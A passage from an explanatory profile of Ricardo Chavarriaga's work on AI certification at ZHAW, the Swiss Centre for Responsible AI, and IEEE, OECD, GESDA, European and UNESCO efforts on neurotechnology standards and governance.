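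The choice of measure matters just as much, because a criterion based only on precision ignores the vehicles that the model fails to detect. This model missed 41% of the mobile cranes. If a site used the model to warn workers about approaching machines, those misses could be more dangerous than false alarms.

Other objectives cover difficult conditions. The team added simulated rain, fog, snow, dust and camera noise to the construction images, and performance fell significantly, especially when they combined several disturbances. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) describes similar tests on a model that classifies images of skin lesions. The model's average accuracy was 72.6% after a small change in brightness and 67.5% after a larger change combined with noise. The paper set no accuracy target for this example, so the measurements alone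 could not show whether the model passed.

The team built software that reruns the tests whenever a developer changes the model or its data, so assessors do not have to repeat all of this work by hand. Rerunning the tests is useful because a certificate for an earlier version of a model may not hold for the current one. The team also recorded the objectives in Jira, a common project management program.

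The 2025 version of the scheme had only two objectives for safety and none specifically for fairness or data privacy, which the team planned to add later. Fairness is hard to assess because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Human oversight is hard to test automatically because it depends on what people do with a system. Large language models give answers that vary with context and are often a matter of judgement, so Forster and colleagues expected to need new objectives and tests for these models.

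Both published examples concern image recognition, so they give little indication of how well the scheme would work for other kinds of AI. But according to ZHAW, an outside organisation, CertX, already bases assessments on it.

### The Swiss Centre for Responsible AI

The Swiss Centre for Responsible AI (SCRAI) began in April 2025 as a project called AI-BRIDGE, led by Chavarriaga. It helps companies and public offices from the time they are still deciding how to use AI. A certification scheme helps later, once an organisation knows what it wants to test.

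Of the four partners, ZHAW contributes technical knowledge and the University of Zurich legal knowledge. The Zurich University of the Arts works on design and users' needs, and the Zurich University of Teacher Education studies how employees and teams respond to AI.

According to ZHAW's project record, *AI-BRIDGE* has a budget of CHF 1,984,351, funded by ZHAW digital and DIZH, a joint digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. The project is due to run until December 2029. If the budget covers the whole period, that is about CHF 418,000 a year, which is modest for a centre with four partner universities.

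The centre launched publicly under its new name in October 2025, at an event during the Zurich AI Festival. Speakers from the Canton of Zurich, Swiss Post and the digital agency Liip described how their organisations approached responsible AI (DIZH, *Launch of the Swiss Center for Responsible AI*, 2025). SCRAI now offers risk assessments, legal reviews, training and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

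SCRAI has since become an independent association. ZHAW's *Shaping AI responsibly*, published in 2026, names Ivo Ruckstuhl as the centre's director. Chavarriaga therefore leads the university project from which the centre grew, but does not direct the centre.

### AI4REALNET

His role is smaller in AI4REALNET, a project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Human operators run these networks, and a wrong decision can have serious consequences. The researchers use simulations of the networks to study how AI could support the operators' decisions.

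Chavarriaga is on this project's team. Judging by the publications in ZHAW's *Responsible AI Innovation* list, his group seems to contribute mainly by studying what such systems must do to be trustworthy. In 2025 he and fifteen others published a framework for AI-based decision systems in critical infrastructure. In the same year he, Anna Fedorova and two ZHAW colleagues published a method for using repeated assessments to work out the requirements for a trustworthy AI system. Fedorova and Chavarriaga also co-wrote, with many others, a 2026 book chapter on how people and AI can work together in safety-critical systems.

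## Work in IEEE and international expert groups

Chavarriaga's work on standards began while he was still at EPFL. In 2016 the IEEE Brain Initiative and the IEEE Standards Association held a one-day session on standards for brain-machine interfaces. Chavarriaga, Carey and colleagues reported that the participants wanted a common vocabulary first, because each research field used its own terms. They also found that existing file formats could not properly record what happens while an interface is in use.

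The association launched a group on neurotechnologies for brain-machine interfacing in May 2017, and Chavarriaga has chaired it since. Around that time he also co-chaired a technical committee on the subject in IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society and sat on the steering committee of the Brain Initiative. By 2020 he chaired the initiative's publications subcommittee.

### Parts and data that do not fit together

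Different people often make the sensors, the decoding program and the device in a brain-computer interface, and these parts may not be compatible. According to *A Roadmap Towards Standards for Neurally Controlled End Effectors* (2021), decoders meant to restore limb movement usually predict how each joint should move. Many powered prostheses instead accept commands such as "take a step forward", which move several joints in sequence, so someone has to write software that translates between the two.

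Without a common protocol, each pairing of a decoder with a device may need its own translation software, so five decoders and four devices could require 20 pieces. A common protocol would reduce that to nine, one for each decoder and each device.

Another laboratory's EEG recordings are similarly hard to reuse if the files omit when each cue appeared, what the user was trying to do or how the device responded. Someone then has to look for this information in the original paper. Laboratories also measured performance in different ways, as Chavarriaga had complained in his 2014 review.

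### The 2020 roadmap

In February 2020 the group published a roadmap, which Chavarriaga edited, of the standards that existed and those that were missing. Its members came from universities, companies and regulatory agencies. Chavarriaga, Soman and colleagues (2020) summarised the findings that May, and Chavarriaga, Cary and colleagues (2021), in *Standardization of Neurotechnology for Brain-Machine Interfacing*, set out the main gaps and priorities in five areas:

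| Area | Gap | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | No established way to synchronise the clocks of different systems | Safety and performance standards for consumer sensors that are consistent with those for clinical devices |
| Controlled devices | Unclear terms for how a brain signal controls a device | Common communication protocols, and standards for sharing control between user and machine |
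| Data | Many separate file formats and software frameworks | Efficient storage and secure exchange, especially while an interface is running |
| User needs | General usability standards, but none specific to these interfaces | Methods and quality measures that suit the technology and its users |
| Performance | No agreed terms, measures or reporting criteria | Tests of the whole system under the conditions of its intended use |

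Sensors were the most standardised area, but the standards still let manufacturers vary size, shape and material, all of which affect how well an interface works.

The performance gap is especially important because developers often test a decoder on old recordings. In real use, people see what the device does and react to it, which changes their next brain signals, and a test on recordings doesn't capture this effect. The roadmap also separates signal quality from system performance, since a headset can record a clean signal while a poor decoder sends the wrong commands.

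The group wanted stricter standards for consumer sensors because people increasingly use data from these sensors for health purposes. Some participants in the 2016 session had also argued that holding consumer and clinical devices to the same standards could make clinical equipment cheaper by allowing larger production runs.

Safety, security and privacy were top priorities across all five areas. Privacy can conflict with data sharing, because a more complete file is more useful to another laboratory but may reveal more about the person. Chavarriaga and colleagues called for encryption within the data formats but did not settle how to balance privacy with data sharing.

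### From identifying a gap to drafting a standard

Chavarriaga's group is an IEEE Industry Connections activity. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *Neurotechnologies for Brain-Machine Interfacing* page, the group looks for gaps in existing standards and suggests how to fill them. It can publish reports, hold workshops and propose new standards, but working groups draft them. A working group needs authorisation from the association's Standards Board for each document. After a ballot on the draft, the board decides whether to approve it.

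The activity led to three working groups. P2731, led by Luigi Bianchi, worked on terminology and the information that a data file should contain. P2794, led by Zach McKinney, worked on what researchers should report when they study interfaces with a living nervous system. P2725.1 deals with the safety of medical microwave imaging.

The first two respond directly to the problems that participants raised in 2016, but other people chaired them. P2794 published early recommendations for implants in *Preliminary Minimum Reporting Requirements for In-Vivo Neural Interface Research* (2021). Chavarriaga has continued to work on reporting, and in 2025 he, Bianchi and five others presented a plan to develop a reporting checklist through a Delphi process. In this process, experts comment on proposals over several rounds until they approach agreement.

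Like IEEE, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on such standards. They set up a joint subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces in November 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43's *Strategic Business Plan for JTC 1/SC 43 in 2025* (2025). China's national standards body runs the subcommittee's secretariat. Unless IEEE and the subcommittee coordinate, they could produce competing standards for the same devices.

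### Responsible neurotechnology and AI governance

Chavarriaga is also vice-chair of the IEEE P7700 working group, which Laura Cabrera chairs. The group is drafting a recommended practice for the responsible design and development of neurotechnologies. In IEEE's terms, a recommended practice is a standard that advises people how to do something.

P7700 is meant to help developers and regulators assess the ethical and social effects of a device during its development. Cabrera told IEEE that it would contain practical guidance, criteria for evaluating each suggested process, and case studies. She said that she and Chavarriaga led the group, and that members helped draft the processes and tools at monthly meetings. The core members came from six countries, but participation had fluctuated and she was looking for more volunteers.

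The Standards Board authorised the project on 21 September 2022, and the group first met in January 2023. Cabrera aimed to start the ballot in early 2026 and publish in early 2027. The group was still developing the document in February 2026, when IEEE Brain's *IEEE Advances Responsible Neurotechnology Standard* (2026) also gave early 2027 as the publication target. The project page, IEEE Standards Association's *Recommended Practice for the Responsible Design and Development of Neurotechnologies*, still lists P7700 as an authorised project, not an approved standard.

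P2863, a recommended practice on how organisations should govern their use of AI, is further along. Gary Marchant chairs its working group, and Chavarriaga chairs the subgroup on principles. The document sets out principles, processes that an organisation's governing body should consider to apply them, and case studies. Some cases deal with conflicting principles. For example, an organisation might be unable to explain a decision fully without revealing someone's private data.

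The project began in February 2020, and the board approved the document more than six years later, on 4 June 2026, according to the IEEE Standards Association. If P7700 appears in early 2027, it will have taken about four and a half years.

Chavarriaga was also deputy leader of a ZHAW project that ran from May 2024 to July 2025 and trained future assessors for CertifAIEd, IEEE's programme for certifying the ethics of AI systems. CertifAIEd is separate from his own team's certAInty scheme. The project included what ZHAW describes as the first such course in Switzerland, three days on algorithmic bias, transparency, privacy and accountability. Participants worked through realistic cases and found it hard to agree on a suitable solution for each. Passing the course was only the first step toward becoming an authorised assessor.

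### What a voluntary standard can enforce

IEEE's P7700 standard is voluntary and not legally binding by itself, so IEEE cannot fine a company for ignoring it or keep the company's product off the market. *Responsible innovation in neurotechnology enterprises* (Garden, Winickoff and colleagues, 2019) classes private standards as "soft law", which has moral or political force but no legal force.

A standard has more effect when someone with power over a developer asks for it. A customer could write it into a contract, or a law could require it. Cabrera expects developers to mention compliance when they apply for funding, and regulators to use the standard as an extra check when products reach the market. A standard can also be useful without any pressure, because a company that follows a common data format can connect its product to more devices from other companies.

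In *Neurotechnologies*, Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi (2023) set out the main objection to relying on voluntary guidance. They report that companies carry out about 70% of research and development in OECD countries but have done little to adopt ethical recommendations. They argue that the recommendations are often too vague to apply and that companies often end up regulating themselves. Shareholders also tend to give little weight to worries about harm to society.

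Their answer is to combine voluntary standards with laws, treaties, regulations and ethical recommendations. This is reasonable, since a law can set a duty and a standard can describe how to fulfil it. P7700's practical guidance could also address the complaint about vagueness. But they are conceding that standards alone are not enough, and nobody can yet know whether companies will use P7700.

### The Geneva Centre for Security Policy

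Chavarriaga wrote the 2023 paper at the end of his fellowship at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that trains officials, hosts diplomatic discussions and advises on policy. The fellowship ran from April 2019 to April 2023, beginning while he was at EPFL and continuing through his first three years at ZHAW.

Sources give him different titles. IEEE Brain in 2020 and the Carnegie Council's *Ricardo Chavarriaga* page use "executive-in-residence". A report on a 2022 talk by GESDA, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, uses "associate fellow". The 2023 paper and his ZHAW profile use "Polymath Fellow", while the centre's profile uses both "associate fellow" and "Polymath Fellow". He may have held the titles one after another, but the ZHAW profile gives a single title for all four years.

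Chavarriaga wrote the paper, which concerns the risks of neurotechnology, with Jean-Marc Rickli and Federico Mantellassi of the centre. Devices could reveal personal information without the user's knowledge. They can also change people in unintended ways. Some patients have reported changes in personality or identity after deep-brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Biased research is another risk. Most brain studies take place in rich countries, so a device based on them may work less well for people elsewhere.

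One response is to create "neurorights", new human rights that protect the mind. Chile has amended its constitution to protect mental privacy and free will. Critics reply that existing rights cover much of this, and that lawmakers cannot easily protect free will when nobody agrees on what it is. A right to "mental integrity", read strictly, might even prohibit brain surgery. Chavarriaga and colleagues still want legislation, but they want it to be limited and easy to update as the technology changes.

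Besides combining different legal and voluntary instruments, they recommend that governments and others:

- build tools to monitor neurotechnologies, their effects and the policies that apply to them
- develop the rules through a worldwide process that includes minorities and people at particular risk
- coordinate those rules with work on AI, data protection, bioethics and bioweapons
- give journalists, policymakers and the public a balanced understanding of the field.

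The proposal for a worldwide process faces the most obvious difficulty, because armed forces may want brain-computer interfaces that help soldiers control machines or stay alert, and a government that fears falling behind has little reason to accept limits. The paper acknowledges this and urges governments not to lower ethical standards for military advantage, but does not explain what would persuade them.

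Chavarriaga also spoke at many meetings on security and human rights during these years. The activities listed on his website under *Standards for Neurotechnology* include a German foreign ministry workshop on arms control in 2021. In 2022 he was an invited expert at a meeting of the UN Human Rights Council's advisory committee and spoke at a conference on the Biological Weapons Convention. The list describes him as a speaker or invited expert at these events and does not give him a post in any of the organisations. The talks let him present ideas that he later published. In Geneva in May 2022 he called for "an integrated toolkit" for governing neurotechnology, much like the combination of instruments in the 2023 paper.

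### The OECD paper and the GESDA observatory

Chavarriaga contributed to the OECD's 2019 working paper on neurotechnology companies but is not one of its four authors. The paper grew out of a workshop in Shanghai in September 2018, which had more than 120 participants from 12 countries. Chavarriaga lists the workshop among his talks and events. The paper also draws on written comments from participants, and its section on standards names him as chair of the IEEE group and reports the group's findings.

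Those findings came out a few months before the roadmap and match it closely. Safety standards for traditional sensors and prosthetic devices were fairly well developed, but there were almost no standards for comparing what complete systems could do or for making them work together. National brain research programmes were also building separate data platforms without clear efforts to make them compatible. The paper proposes informal community guidelines for early-stage technologies and industry standards for mature ones, so that rules are not fixed before developers know what works.

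In December 2019 the OECD adopted a separate Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology, with nine principles. Member countries negotiated the Recommendation, whereas the working paper does not represent the OECD's official views. Chavarriaga's documented contribution is to the working paper.

He had a larger role in GESDA's Anticipation Observatory, a tool to help diplomats and other decision-makers follow new technologies. He led the project in which ZHAW's Centre for Artificial Intelligence advised the Observatory on the state of the technology, its possible effects and existing rules from July 2023 to December 2025. An earlier ZHAW record lists it as the "Neurotechnology Compass", with Daria Robinson and him as leaders.

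GESDA chose neurotechnology for the observatory's first pilot, with a prototype planned for the end of 2024. Users would be able to filter information by its relevance to development, security or human rights. The plan resembles the monitoring tool that Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi had recommended in April 2023. GESDA already knew of the idea by then, since Chavarriaga had spoken in a session on the compass at its summit in October 2022.

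### Governing brain data

Researchers can learn more from brain recordings when they combine data from many countries, but these countries differ in their laws and attitudes to privacy. Chavarriaga co-authored two papers on this subject, *International data governance for neuroscience* (2021, 13 authors) and *Towards a governance framework for brain data* (2022, 20 authors).

Chavarriaga's position in the author lists, fourth and ninth, indicates little about his share of the work because most of the names are in alphabetical order. Damian Eke, first author of the 2021 paper, later wrote with him about assessing the colonial legacy in AI. Rickli co-authored the 2022 paper, a year before he and Chavarriaga published their own.

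At ZHAW, Chavarriaga co-led the project that followed, Brain Research International Data Governance & Exchange, which ran in two phases from November 2023 to April 2025. According to ZHAW, the project aimed to develop an international framework for governing brain data, starting with the technical, legal, ethical and organisational obstacles. He, Eke and eight others reported on the subject at a conference in 2025.

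### The European charter and the UNESCO recommendation

Chavarriaga is one of twelve authors of the European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025). His co-authors include researchers, patient representatives, people from companies and a European Commission official. The charter sets out principles for organisations that develop, use or oversee neurotechnologies. The authors held a public consultation on it.

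The charter calls for more consistent European rules for medical and consumer EEG systems. Under European law, an EEG system for medical use needs approval before it goes on sale, but a similar consumer product needs only the CE mark, which indicates that it conforms to EU product rules. The IEEE roadmap had also touched on this difference.

The charter is not binding. The European Brain Council presents this as an advantage, since a charter is quicker to update than a regulation and organisations outside Europe can adopt it too. These are good reasons to have a charter as well as laws, but the objection remains that companies have mostly ignored voluntary guidance. ZHAW reports that important European organisations have endorsed the charter, but this does not show that they have changed how they work.

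The UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology has much wider reach. Member states decided in November 2023 to prepare it and adopted it two years later at their General Conference in Samarkand. Smedley (2025) reports that it took effect on 12 November 2025. Like the charter, it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, though UNESCO asks governments, research organisations and companies to take its provisions into account.

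ZHAW's *CAI contributes actively to the development of recommendations on the responsible development* credits Chavarriaga with contributing to both documents, but he had a different role in each. UNESCO had already assembled experts to work on the recommendation, including Marcello Ienca, first author of the 2022 paper on brain data. Chavarriaga joined the Swiss delegation when governments negotiated the text in Paris from 12 to 16 May 2025, the last step before the recommendation went to the General Conference.
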